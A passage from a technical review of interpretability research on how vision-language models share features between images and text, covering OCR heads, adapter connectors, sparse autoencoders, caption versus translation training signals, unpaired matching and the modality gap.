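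In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separately identified the attention heads that Qwen2-VL-2B uses to transcribe text in images and those it uses to copy a passage from a typed document. The two lists of 20 heads shared 13 for running text and 17 for tables. Removing the transcription heads for running text cut the score for retrieving typed text from 0.91 to 0.36, and removing the copying heads badly damaged transcription. In a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, the heads overlapped about as much, but removing the transcription heads for running text barely affected typed retrieval. A model can therefore use some of the same components for both formats, although copying a word requires much less than representing its meaning.

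### From printed words to photographs

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared the two columns and the two rows of the table in one experiment. The researchers replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" in multiple-choice questions with pictures of those things, about four or five per question. Accuracy fell in all 42 models, by 4 to 47 percentage points and by 20 on average. Adding blank white images to the original questions changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the extra length does not explain the drop. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers used pictures of the printed words instead.

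Most of the difficulty therefore came from the change in content. A reader can't tell from a picture of a card whether the question concerns the card, its suit or its colour, but can tell from the printed word. To try to limit this ambiguity, Hua and colleagues kept only questions that another model could still answer from captions of the pictures. Two people asked to identify the pictured concepts were right about 90 per cent of the time, so some pictures could still be misread, which may account for part of the drop. Models trained to reason at length lost 10 points on average, compared with 26 for the others.

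The models' internal vectors follow the same order. van Sprang and colleagues paired each of 1,000 photographs with a typed label and an image of the written label, then averaged the vectors for each input. The images of written labels matched the typed labels more closely than the photographs did. One would expect this if content matters more than format, because an image of a written label contains only the word, while a photograph of a dog also shows the room around it.

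Photographs are still linked to words, however, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They identified the attention heads that four models use to read words printed on photographs, then forced those heads to attend to other parts of the picture. When they directed the heads at a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers".

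Feucht and colleagues combined the weights of these heads into a single matrix and applied it to the vectors of individual patches. Even at the input to the language model, the result was often a word for what the patch showed, such as "cloud" for a piece of sky. They also used the matrix in reverse to edit a picture's vectors, and one edit made Qwen3-VL-2B describe an ant as an iPod on a plant stem. Although patches have no entries in the vocabulary, a fixed linear map can often turn a patch's vector into a suitable word.

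## Check whether the encoders were trained separately or jointly

When a simple map links image patches to words, the image encoder and the language model may have arranged their concepts in similar ways before they were joined, or the training that joined them may have produced the match. Translated captions don't have this ambiguity, because one network learns English and French from the first step, with the same task in both, so any features they share developed inside that network. For images, a reader has to know how the developers built the model before interpreting a shared feature.

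### How developers build an adapter model

The usual recipe starts with two finished networks. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, took CLIP, an image encoder that had learned to match pictures with captions, and Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model with 26 layers. They froze both, meaning that training could not change their weights, and trained only a connector between them. The connector was a single matrix W, which they applied to each of the 256 vectors vᵢ that CLIP computes for a picture:

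pᵢ = Wvᵢ

Venhoff and colleagues trained the connector on 595,000 images with captions and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers.

Krojer and colleagues give the loss, the quantity that this kind of training reduces:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, image)

The sum covers only the tokens of the caption, so the model never has to predict the next image patch. Suppose that, given the photograph of the sofa and the words "A grey", the model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.1. That token adds −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.8 would reduce this to about 0.2, so training adjusts the connector until the patches that show the dog make the word "dog" likely. A detail such as a crease in the cushion affects the loss only if it helps to predict a word.

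A model trained on English and French captions has to predict the next word in both languages. An adapter model uses pictures to predict text, but doesn't use text to predict pictures. This pushes the image vectors towards features that the language model already has, and does little to make the model represent anything that captions leave out. The training therefore directly encourages some of the sharing that researchers find in adapter models.

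If the developers kept the language model frozen, any of its features that respond to pictures must have come from text. But developers often train the language model further, as they did with Qwen2-VL, and its features may then have changed to suit the images.

### One matrix between two frozen networks

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) gave the classic evidence that the two structures already agree. They trained a single matrix to map image features into GPT-J, a frozen language model trained only on text. A matrix can rotate, stretch and combine directions, but it can't compute complicated new concepts. If GPT-J wrote good captions, the encoder must already have arranged its concepts in a way GPT-J could use.

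Merullo and colleagues compared encoders trained on different amounts of language. The caption score in the table (CIDEr) is higher when a caption shares informative words with the captions people wrote for the same photograph.

| Image encoder | What it had learned from | Caption score | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Nothing | 5 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | Images alone | 22 | 13% |
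| NF-ResNet50 | Images with category labels | 36 | 43% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 55 | 59% |

The random encoder is an essential control because GPT-J can already produce typical captions, and a trained matrix might have exploited that. The low scores show that the encoder has to contribute something. BEIT is the more interesting case because it was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, without labels or captions. Its captions seldom named the right animal, but the wrong animals resembled the right ones about as closely as they did with the other encoders. Some agreement between vision and language can evidently arise even when the image encoder is trained without any text.

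Much of the success still depends on language. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT further trained to classify images, the caption score rose from 22 to 51. On questions about pictures, with four examples to follow, GPT-J scored 32 per cent with ordinary BEIT, lower than its 37 per cent with no picture. BEIT's features also distinguished fine categories less well, so the matrix was probably not the main obstacle.

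Even a single matrix has many weights that can amplify some features and discard others. The one for CLIP had 3,072 × 4,096 weights, or about 12.6 million.

*Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) added a linear layer in the other direction, from text to image features, again with both networks frozen. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared stricter and looser connectors between the language model Vicuna and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. A rotation scored 35 on the same caption measure, an ordinary linear layer 29 and a two-layer network 47. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can't create an arrangement that the encoder lacks, and its score is evidence of existing agreement between the two models. The two-layer network's higher score suggests that reshaping the image features still helps. But the linear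 layer scored lower than the rotation even though it can express any rotation, so the scores partly reflect how well each connector was fitted. Shen and colleagues caution that a coarse match doesn't guarantee a match for actions and relationships.

### What the connector's training contributes

Krojer and colleagues varied the training. In one of their models, built from CLIP and the language model OLMo-7B, 72 per cent of patches had a fitting word among their closest neighbours. The figure barely changed when they replaced the three-layer connector with a single matrix, and it rose to 78 per cent when they also trained the language model.

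They then trained the connector on a task in which the model, instead of writing captions, had to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. Only 38 per cent of patches now had a fitting word, and those words were mostly generic, such as "upper" and "background". The encoder and the language model were unchanged, so whatever structure they shared was still there, but the new task did not require the connector to use it. The match also took time to develop. Only 12 per cent of patches were readable after 800 training examples, compared with 75 per cent after 48,000.

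Both explanations are therefore partly right. The two networks' representations are similar enough for a simple map to work, and training on captions finds that map. But readable patches don't guarantee good captions. Models with DINOv2 had patches about as readable as those of the other models, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or a similar encoder.

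How much of the match was there already? Three controls help to answer this, and each excludes a different explanation.

| Control | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random encoder | The connector and language model can produce the result without learned image features | The result needs structure that the encoder learned |
| Encoder never trained with text | Language did not have to shape the encoder | The match may depend on captions or labels in the encoder's training |
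| Concepts withheld from the connector | The map extends to concepts it was not fitted to | The connector may have learned its links one concept at a time |

The last control is to remove every dog from the connector's training data, in both pictures and captions, and then show the model the photograph of the sofa. The encoder would still recognise dogs, and the language model would still represent the word. If a map fitted to cats, cars and chairs also mapped the dog to the right place, the two networks must have placed dogs similarly in relation to everything else. This test needs an encoder that never learned from text, since CLIP's training has already linked pictures of dogs to the word. Merullo and Krojer and their colleagues trained their connectors on broad collections of captions, which probably included most of the concepts they tested, so their results don't show whether a connector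 works for concepts missing from its training data. Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing models that haven't been connected.

### The layer where image vectors resemble text

Researchers disagree about how early this match appears inside the language model. Because Gemma was frozen, Venhoff and colleagues could examine it with SAEs made for the original text model. At each layer, they measured how accurately the SAE reconstructed the image vectors and how many features it used. They also had GPT-4o check whether the description of any of the three most active features matched something in the picture. For comparison, they gave Gemma similar information as text. All three measures converged at about layer 18 of 26, and Venhoff and colleagues concluded that image vectors are misaligned with the language model's features before that layer.

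Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* by making images from word vectors. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its vector, minus that of plain grey, pointed in nearly the same direction. They counted the word and image as aligned at that layer if GPT-5 could name the subject of the finished image.

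When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about half of the activities at layer 1, but almost no famous people or nationalities. Only animals were reliably recognisable without this hint, and the 70 per cent score for seasons is less impressive because there are only four to choose from. Some of the images contained written words instead of a picture of the thing. A failure is weak evidence, because adjusting the pixels may have gone wrong. In Gemma 3, recognition collapsed at layers 15 and 20, but the same method worked in the middle layers of another model, InternVL 3.

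The two results may be compatible. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors can resemble middle-layer word vectors as soon as they enter the language model. When the language model was frozen, the image vectors then changed little. Their cosine similarity to their own starting point (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while that of word vectors often dropped below 0.4 within four layers. An SAE trained on words at layer 2 would therefore fit image vectors badly even if their content were readable, and the fit would improve in later layers, once the word vectors had come to resemble the image vectors.

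Vector length may also contribute. In Krojer and colleagues' models, image vectors were often ten to a hundred times as long as word vectors. Venhoff and colleagues' error measure grows with the square of a vector's length, so it could exaggerate the mismatch if Gemma's image vectors were also long. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted averages and then compared only the vectors' directions.

Nearest-neighbour methods can also produce false matches. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues explained that readability had dropped sharply at some layers of three widely used models because a few word vectors were the closest neighbours of most patches, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed these false neighbours and brought readability to roughly 50 to 80 per cent across all layers.

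### Whether text features stay valid after images are added

Researchers can look for shared features without training a new SAE if one trained on text still describes the model after it has learned to process images. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, in notes on work in progress, applied text SAEs from Gemma 2B to a model built on Gemma 2B that also accepts images. At the input, the most common feature among dolphin pictures was described as being about recipes and server deployment. By layer 10, the most common feature, found for 88 of 100 dolphin pictures, was about underwater animals and marine research.

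At layer 12, a feature described as concerning cloud computing appeared for 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. Clouds in the sky and cloud computing have only the word "cloud" in common, so the pictures may have activated features tied to the word as well as features for the thing. The description could also be too narrow, if the feature responds to "cloud" in any sense. Either way, a feature shared by pictures and text may represent a name more than what the picture shows.

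Two other exploratory tests were encouraging. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that the most active features for images and text in LLaVA 1.5 overlapped for most of the categories it examined. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) used a text-trained SAE to classify pictures from the activations of PaliGemma 2. But classification is a weak test of meaning, because a classifier can use any feature that varies reliably with the category, even if the feature represents something unrelated, such as recipes.

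Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, checked text and image positions separately. They started with SAEs for the text model Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE, which adds images to that model. When they trained only on text positions, the feature directions stayed close to the originals at every layer. When they trained only on image positions, the directions changed substantially in the early layers and stayed close to the originals only in later ones. The adapted SAEs left an average of 3.7 per cent of the variance unexplained at image positions, compared with 0.5 per cent at text positions. A text SAE can therefore remain valid for the text in a multimodal model but represent the images poorly.

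About 5 per cent of features both responded to images and had turned relatively far. The researchers counted only the quarter of features that had turned most, so this figure depends on their cut-offs and isn't a natural measure of how much the model changed.

Learning from images can also change how a model handles text. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer on text puzzles such as "red circle, green triangle; the circle is item A, the triangle is item B; which item is red?" It scored perfectly on puzzles with up to eight objects but averaged 37 per cent on longer ones. After further training, first with pictures in place of the list of shapes and then with a mixture of pictures and text, its score on the longer text puzzles rose to 70 per cent.

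The original model had mostly relied on an object's position in the list. The retrained model matched the content instead, probably because position is less reliable in images. Training on text with meaningless filler tokens raised the score to 58 per cent, so training on longer inputs explains part of the gain but apparently not all. Buzeta and colleagues found similar but smaller shifts when they compared three generations of Qwen language models with their image-reading versions, although those versions may differ in other ways. So a text feature can keep its direction while the computation around it changes.

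### Models trained on text and images together

Joint training restores two of the conditions that languages have in a language model. Both kinds of input share a network from the start and, in some models, the loss covers both. Even so, *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) found greater separation between them in two jointly trained models, Chameleon and Emu3, than in four models that developers had built from existing language models.

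| Models | Starting point | Loss on image positions | Image input | Image and text vectors in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | From scratch | Yes | Codes for local appearance | Separate |
| Janus, VILA-U | Language model | Yes | Features from encoders trained with text | Mixed |
| LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral | Language model | No | Features from an image encoder | Mixed |

The typical cosine similarity between image and text vectors stayed below 0.10 at every layer in Chameleon, fell from about 0.2 to 0 in Emu3, and rose from 0.2 to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision. When Serra and colleagues sorted the vectors into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only images or only text.

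The jointly trained models could still describe pictures, so information had to pass from the image to the text somewhere. Much of it passed through one position, a marker that ends the image, which Serra and colleagues call a narrow gate. When they blocked the text positions from reading this marker, Chameleon's caption score fell from 48 to 4. When they blocked the text positions from reading the image positions instead, it fell only to 27. LLaVA-OneVision's score, by contrast, hardly changed without the marker but fell from 98 to 1 without the image positions. In Emu3, the marker mattered more than the image positions for captions, but slightly less for questions about pictures.

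Serra and colleagues also used patching, replacing the marker's vector with one from a picture of a different animal. Chameleon's output then favoured the new animal about 90 per cent of the time, and Emu3's about 75 per cent. The same change had no measurable effect on LLaVA-OneVision. A search for shared features in a model like Chameleon should therefore include the marker, because averaging only over the image patches could miss the place where the picture's content becomes available to the text.

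Zeng and colleagues found in other models that image and text vectors can be far apart and still share directions. Serra and colleagues showed that the two sets of vectors are separated, but they did not look for individual features, so their results don't show how many features the two sets share.

Serra and colleagues suggest that joint training keeps images and text apart because a model that has to produce both may develop separate ways of handling each. The next word of a caption depends on what the picture means, while the next image code depends heavily on nearby colours and textures. But Janus and VILA-U are also trained to predict images, and they behave like LLaVA-OneVision, so that training can't fully explain the separation.

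Chameleon and Emu3 differ from the other four in two further ways: they were trained from scratch, and their image codes describe local appearance rather than objects. With only two such models, nobody can tell which difference matters. Testing a model trained from scratch with an encoder that already represents objects would help, but this comparison doesn't include one. The design does not make the gate inevitable. When Serra and colleagues hid the marker during a short period of further training, the models learned to pass the information through other positions.

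A jointly trained model may also reserve some of its weights for one modality, for example with separate MLPs (often called experts) for image and text positions. A neuron in an image-only MLP can't respond to a word, so a search for shared neurons there would find none. Shared directions would remain possible, because both MLPs would add their outputs to a residual stream of the same form. Janus offers limited evidence on a milder division. It has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, but its image and text vectors still mix in the late layers.

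## Compare caption pairs with translated text as training signals

A language model has to learn from data which pictures go with which words, however developers connect images to it. The data are usually caption pairs, each a picture with a text that describes part of it. The nearest equivalent for languages is parallel text, the same passage in two languages. Both seem to teach a model that two inputs mean the same thing, but a caption writer picks out a few things in the picture, while a translator tries to keep everything in the original.

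The caption "A grey dog asleep on a red sofa" leaves out the dog's four legs, which readers take for granted. The dog's owner might instead have written "Bella after her walk", which mentions a name and a walk that the image doesn't show. Captions can also be wrong. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that more than half of the supposedly matching clips and captions in one large video collection did not match.

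### Three bits out of ten

Suppose ten independent yes-or-no attributes describe every picture in a collection, such as whether the animal is a dog, whether it is asleep, whether the sofa is red and whether a lamp is on. If yes and no are equally likely for each attribute, a picture carries ten bits of information, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pictures. A caption states only the first three attributes, so there are 2³ = 8 possible captions, and each fits 2⁷ = 128 pictures.

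A code shared by the picture and its caption can therefore hold at most three bits, enough to distinguish eight images. It can't include information about the lamp, because nothing in the caption depends on the lamp. By contrast, an English text that states all ten attributes shares all ten bits with a faithful French translation.

CLIP and similar encoders learn from caption pairs through a contrastive objective, which pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes the others apart. Each training step takes a batch of pictures with their captions. For picture i, the loss is

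L = −log [ exp(τ xᵢ·yᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(τ xᵢ·yⱼ) ]

where xᵢ is the picture's vector, yᵢ is its caption's vector, and the sum covers every caption in the batch. All vectors have length 1, so xᵢ·yⱼ is a cosine similarity, and τ is a learned number that sets how much differences in similarity count. A matching term asks each caption to find its picture.

Take a batch of four pairs with τ = 10. If a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other three, the true caption gets a probability of 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Raising the first similarity to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.95 and cuts the loss to 0.05. (These figures are invented.)

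Recording the lamp in the picture's vector would not help match the picture to its caption, and would usually make the match worse. The caption's vector has no component for the lamp, and in a vector of fixed length, representing the lamp leaves less room for "dog".

### Changing how much the captions reveal

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of incomplete captions by changing the captions but not the pictures. They generated pictures of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption named the digit and all these properties, as in "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue". Other versions named the digit but fewer of the properties. They trained small contrastive models on each version.

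One was the modality gap, the geometric separation between image and text embeddings in a space meant to be common to both. The other was the bias towards objects, here the digits. For this they took the average similarity between pictures with the same object, subtracted the average for pictures with different objects, and did the same for attributes:

bias = ½ [ (same object − different object) − (same attribute − different attribute) ]

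If sharing a digit raises the similarity of two pictures by 0.5 and sharing a colour raises it by 0.1, the bias is 0.2.

As the captions named more properties, the modality gap and the object bias shrank and the models became more accurate. With full captions, training could close the modality gap even when the image and text vectors started far apart.

Schrodi and colleagues propose that the object bias depends on how reliably captions mention something that is in the picture. Word frequency doesn't seem to explain it, because words for attributes are more common than words for objects in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images. They trained five more models, each on captions that always named one particular property, such as the digit, colour or thickness, and another chosen at random. Each model became biased towards the property that its captions always named. The image encoder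 doesn't have access to the caption, so it does best by concentrating on details that captions nearly always include. The bias was weaker in the text encoder, which receives the whole caption, and the details in a caption are usually in the picture.

The modality gap follows from the same uncertainty. When a caption leaves out much of what its picture shows, the encoders can bring the matching pair only so close together, and they can lower the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. The loss compares pictures only with texts, so pushing mismatched pairs apart tends to move all the pictures away from all the texts.

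Schrodi and colleagues repeated the test on CC12M, a collection of web images, using full captions, random halves of captions and random quarters. Fuller captions again gave a smaller modality gap. This test is less precise because shortening a caption at random can remove the object as easily as an attribute.

In the most informative control, which used no text, two image encoders with identical starting weights learned to match pictures with copies of themselves. The two encoders' average vectors ended up 0.06 apart. The distance was 0.27 when the second copy was randomly cropped and resized half of the time. A difference in information can therefore separate two sets of vectors even when both come from pictures. Other causes may add to the separation between images and text.

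These results are more about geometry and emphasis than the number of shared features. Even a strong object bias doesn't mean that a model lacks features for attributes. Most of the 98 published models that Schrodi and colleagues examined were biased towards objects, but the bias had no clear relation to how well a model recognised attributes.

### Which properties a model can recover

Cai and colleagues prove that, for a simplified contrastive objective, the best possible encoders depend only on properties that captions state and never get wrong. For example, if a picture shows a large black cat and the caption describes a red cat, the caption omits the size and misstates the colour, so only the shape is reliable.

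The argument is that the best encoders give a picture and its caption the same vector, so the picture's vector cannot depend on a property the caption omits, because that property can change while the caption stays the same. The caption's vector also cannot depend on a colour that captions sometimes get wrong, because the stated colour can change while the picture stays the same. The objective also rewards spreading the vectors out, so the encoders have to use every remaining property.

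Adding more captions doesn't help if they omit and distort the same things as the existing ones. If no caption mentions lamps, for example, a model learns no more about lamps from a billion captions than from a million.

A simulation by Cai and colleagues closely resembles the ten-attribute example. They generated artificial "pictures" from ten numerical properties and "captions" from one to ten of those properties. When the properties were independent, a small network could recover the ones in the caption from the learned vectors almost perfectly, and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the properties were correlated, it could partly predict the omitted ones too. Real photographs have many such correlations. For example, a caption that mentions snow also indicates that the scene is probably bright and that people are wearing coats. The three-bit limit therefore applies strictly only to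 independent attributes.

The proof assumes unlimited data and captions that always omit the same properties, but real captions mention colour only sometimes. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) considers captions that cover a concept unevenly. For example, if most captions about dogs come from pictures of dalmatians, the average caption vector for "dog" shifts towards dalmatians. The hierarchy of concepts can still carry over between pictures and text if the shift is small enough.

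Cai and colleagues also counted words in LAION-400M, another web collection. A typical colour term appeared in 2.16 per cent of captions, a typical object term in 1.63 per cent, and a typical photo-editing term in only 0.01 per cent. Two models trained on these captions recognised animals and objects better than emotions or character traits. This is weak evidence for the theory, because emotions are also harder to judge from a photograph, and the counts don't measure whether the thing was in the picture. Omission can even be useful, since leaving out properties that later changed made the vectors learned in the simulation more reliable under the new conditions.

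### Longer captions and captions written by models

If captions leave out too much, developers can ask a model to describe each picture at greater length. *BioCAP* (2025) does this for images of living things, because a species label doesn't describe the individual in the picture. It gives the captioning model biological knowledge to reduce hallucinations, or invented details.

Several synthetic captions per picture can also help. *i1* (2026) reports that they improved results in controlled tests with a model that generates images from text, especially when there were few different images to learn from. If developers crop a picture after a model has captioned it, the caption may mention things that are no longer there. In the same tests, captioning the cropped version instead made little difference to the results, so training seems to tolerate some mismatches. However, the tests measured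 the quality of generated images, not the number of shared features.

Extra captions add more information when they differ from one another. If each caption stated three of the ten attributes at random, five captions would together cover 10 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 8.3 attributes on average, but if all five stated dog, asleep and red, they would cover only three.

Long captions introduce their own errors. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) trains an encoder on detailed descriptions. People have written too few of these, so the paper relies on synthetic ones, which it acknowledges may contain biases and hallucinations. A captioning model already links pictures to words, so a new model trained on its captions may learn those links, including the mistaken ones.

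### Languages can match without translations

Parallel text may be a better training signal than captions, but aligning languages takes little of it. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) starts with word vectors learned separately from Spanish and English. It fits a linear map from one set to the other by training a second network to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones and adjusting the map until that network fails. It then refines the map using a provisional dictionary of words whose vectors now lie close together. The method translated up to 83.3 per cent of Spanish words correctly, about as many as methods that start with a real dictionary. It also worked for English and Esperanto.

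*A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) reviews other methods that instead compare the pattern of distances between words in each language. In *SimAlign* (2020), Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues used multilingual vectors learned without parallel text to match words between sentences and their translations. For English and German, their method scored 5 percentage points higher than a good statistical method trained on 100,000 translated sentences.

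Matching two finished sets of vectors doesn't show that a single model would share features without translations. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tested this directly by training four models with 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish, chosen as a difficult pair because the languages are very different. Translated sentence pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the text.

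All four models developed a similar degree of sharing. In layers 14 and 15, nearly 60 per cent of the neurons showed little or no preference for either language, with or without parallel text. A correlation measure that allows for linear differences between the languages peaked at about 0.7 in every model. Parallel text may have sped up sharing early in training, and it slightly reduced the number of neurons specific to one language. Plain cosine similarity was a poor guide to sharing, because even an untrained model gave translations a higher similarity than random pairs, possibly because names look alike in both languages.

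The training text for the model with no translation pairs may still include some translations. To keep the topics comparable, Leino and Tiedemann drew 5 per cent of every model's text from the translation collections, so this model's text may contain some sentences and their translations, unpaired. Ordinary web text also contains translations, such as a thesis abstract given in two languages.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the effect of such accidents. They took web text in English and either French, German or Spanish. About 2 per cent of the documents mixed languages, and 14 per cent of those contained translations, or roughly one document in 350 overall. They trained models from scratch on four versions of the text.

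| Training text | Translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No mixed documents | 9.8 |
| No mixed documents except those with translations | 20.2 |
| No mixed documents except those that switch language without translating | 12.4 |

BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. Part of the drop came from the models often answering in English instead of German. Their German translations also lost detail, with "kids" becoming the German word for "family". Scores for reasoning and understanding barely changed.

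The internal vectors show a similar division. In a middle layer, the nearest neighbour of a sentence was its translation 93.7 per cent of the time after training on all documents and 92.5 per cent after training without the mixed ones. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7 to 55.1 per cent. Whole sentences can therefore match across languages with almost no parallel text, but a small amount of it makes the links between words much more precise. The filter would have missed a text and its translation on separate pages, so even the models trained without mixed documents were trained on some translations.

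*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) found that placing each document next to its translation during training did not consistently improve language understanding on its own, but a two-stage approach did.

Very different languages remain harder to match, as Dufter and Schütze's test with reversed word order suggested. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, got poor results when they matched English and Chinese sentences using one encoder for each language. Combining several encoders largely solved the problem, so the poor results came from the method rather than from too little shared structure between the languages.

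### Pictures can match without captions, but less precisely

The same idea works for images up to a point. Suppose three groups of pictures, A, B and C, have to be matched with the words "cat", "dog" and "car". The distances between the groups are 0.2 for A and B, 0.9 for A and C, and 0.7 for B and C. The distances between the words are 0.3 for cat and dog, 0.9 for cat and car, and 0.8 for dog and car. A computer can try all six possible matches and add up the squared differences in distance. (These figures are invented.)

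| A | B | C | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | car | 0.02 |
| dog | cat | car | 0.06 |
| cat | car | dog | 0.86 |

The other three matches also score worse than the first. The car is easy to find because it is far from everything else, but telling the cat from the dog depends on small differences that could easily be noise.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, applied this method to ten classes of objects, which can be matched in more than 3.6 million ways. With DINOv2, which learned from images alone, they matched 80 per cent of the classes correctly on one set of pictures and 100 per cent on another. Chance would give 10 per cent. They first averaged the pictures in each class, which relied on people having already sorted them. When a computer grouped the pictures instead, the best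 accuracy on the first set was 51 per cent.

Schnaus and colleagues also tried larger problems and had good results with some sets of up to about 40 classes. But they chose those sets because the distances between pictures agreed with the distances between words when the two were correctly matched, which requires knowing the correct matches in advance. So the results show that well-matched sets exist, but not that a typical set of 40 classes would match. The computation required also meant that their method could guarantee the best match only for up to 40 classes. They add that a concept such as freedom of speech may have no counterpart in pictures.

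Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, matched individual pictures with captions. They took the pictures from one half of a dataset and the captions from the other, so no picture's own caption was available. Their method first matches large clusters and then refines the result with a rotation. On average, 15.4% of captions ranked above a picture's true caption, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, and 50% for chance. The matches were usually the right kind of scene but not the right picture.

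A few true pairs improved the result considerably. With 20 pairs, the method did at least as well as five of seven rival methods did with 1,000 pairs. *SOTAlign* (2026) also combines limited paired data with large amounts of unpaired data. As in adapter models, the pairs seem mainly to link arrangements that already partly agree.

In November 2026, Yin and colleagues made matching without paired data far more reliable. They ran several image encoders on the same pictures and several text encoders on the same texts, pooled the vectors on each side, and matched the two pools. They also applied the method to English and Chinese sentences, which allows a rare comparison of matching across languages with matching across modalities.

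| Material | Error with one encoder on each side | Error with pooled encoders | Error with true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and captions | 0.146 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| English and Chinese sentences | 0.277 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| Radiology images and captions | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Molecules and descriptions | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Matching English and Chinese sentences worked nearly as well without pairs as with them. In one run without pairs, the correct Chinese sentence ranked first for 89.5 per cent of English sentences, compared with 92.9 per cent when Yin and colleagues used true pairs. On a separate set of photographs, the correct caption ranked first for 22 per cent without pairs and 36 per cent with them. The tests differed in size and difficulty, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but pairs clearly helped more with photographs than with languages.

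In radiology and chemistry, a linear map fitted with true pairs did much better than chance, so the two sides had some structure in common. But matching without pairs could not find it.

### Would better captions close the difference?

In the digit experiment, full captions could close the modality gap. This supports the idea that captions are poor translations, and that images would match text as well as languages match each other if the captions were good enough. But the researchers had built those pictures from a short list of properties and could name them all. The result may not extend to photographs, such as one of a dog on a sofa, because nobody has such a list for them.

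The language results are a stronger objection. If English and Finnish share features to the same degree with and without translation pairs, the quality of the pairs can't be the main reason languages share features. They more likely share features because one network predicts both languages and people write about similar things in both. Better captions would not create these conditions for images, but they might make a rough match between images and text precise, as accidental translations do for languages.

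Existing results with detailed captions are mixed. Schnaus and colleagues found roughly the same pattern with three sets of detailed descriptions as with short captions, although one type of text vector did much worse. Yin and colleagues fitted their pooled method to the same three sets and tested it on short captions. The error was 0.010 for one set, above 0.3 for the other two, and 0.024 when all three were combined. Each set was smaller than the collection of short captions, so too little data probably contributed to the failures, along with any effect of the longer text. A cleaner test would use the same photographs and vary only the amount of detail in the captions.

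## Measure the gap between modalities and the gap between languages

In Schrodi and colleagues' digit experiment, fuller captions made the modality gap smaller. The gap takes only a few lines of code to compute, but its size is a poor score for how much a model's images and text have in common, because it measures only where the two sets of vectors lie. Vectors for different languages also lie apart, even in models that share features between those languages.

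### How to compute the gap

Take n photographs with vectors x₁ to xₙ and n captions with vectors y₁ to yₙ, all scaled to length 1. The gap is the distance between the two averages:

gap = ‖(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n − (y₁ + … + yₙ)/n‖

The gap is 0 when the averages coincide and can't exceed 2. Liang, Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea in *Mind the Gap* (2022) and measured a gap of 0.82 in CLIP, using 5,000 captioned photographs. They found the same kind of separation in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

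Some later papers report the angle between the two averages instead. Others train a linear classifier to tell image vectors from text vectors. Its accuracy is about 50 per cent if the two sets are thoroughly mixed and 100 per cent if a flat boundary separates them.

The formula uses only averages, so the gap doesn't depend on which caption belongs to which photograph. If someone shuffled the captions, giving the photograph of the sleeping dog a caption about a bus, CLIP's gap would still be 0.82.

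### Where the gap comes from

According to Liang and colleagues, the gap between modalities exists before training starts. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs to vectors that point in nearly the same direction, forming a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, pairs of pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Even random noise produced a cone. Each new set of random weights produced a different cone, so two encoders start apart whatever their inputs are.

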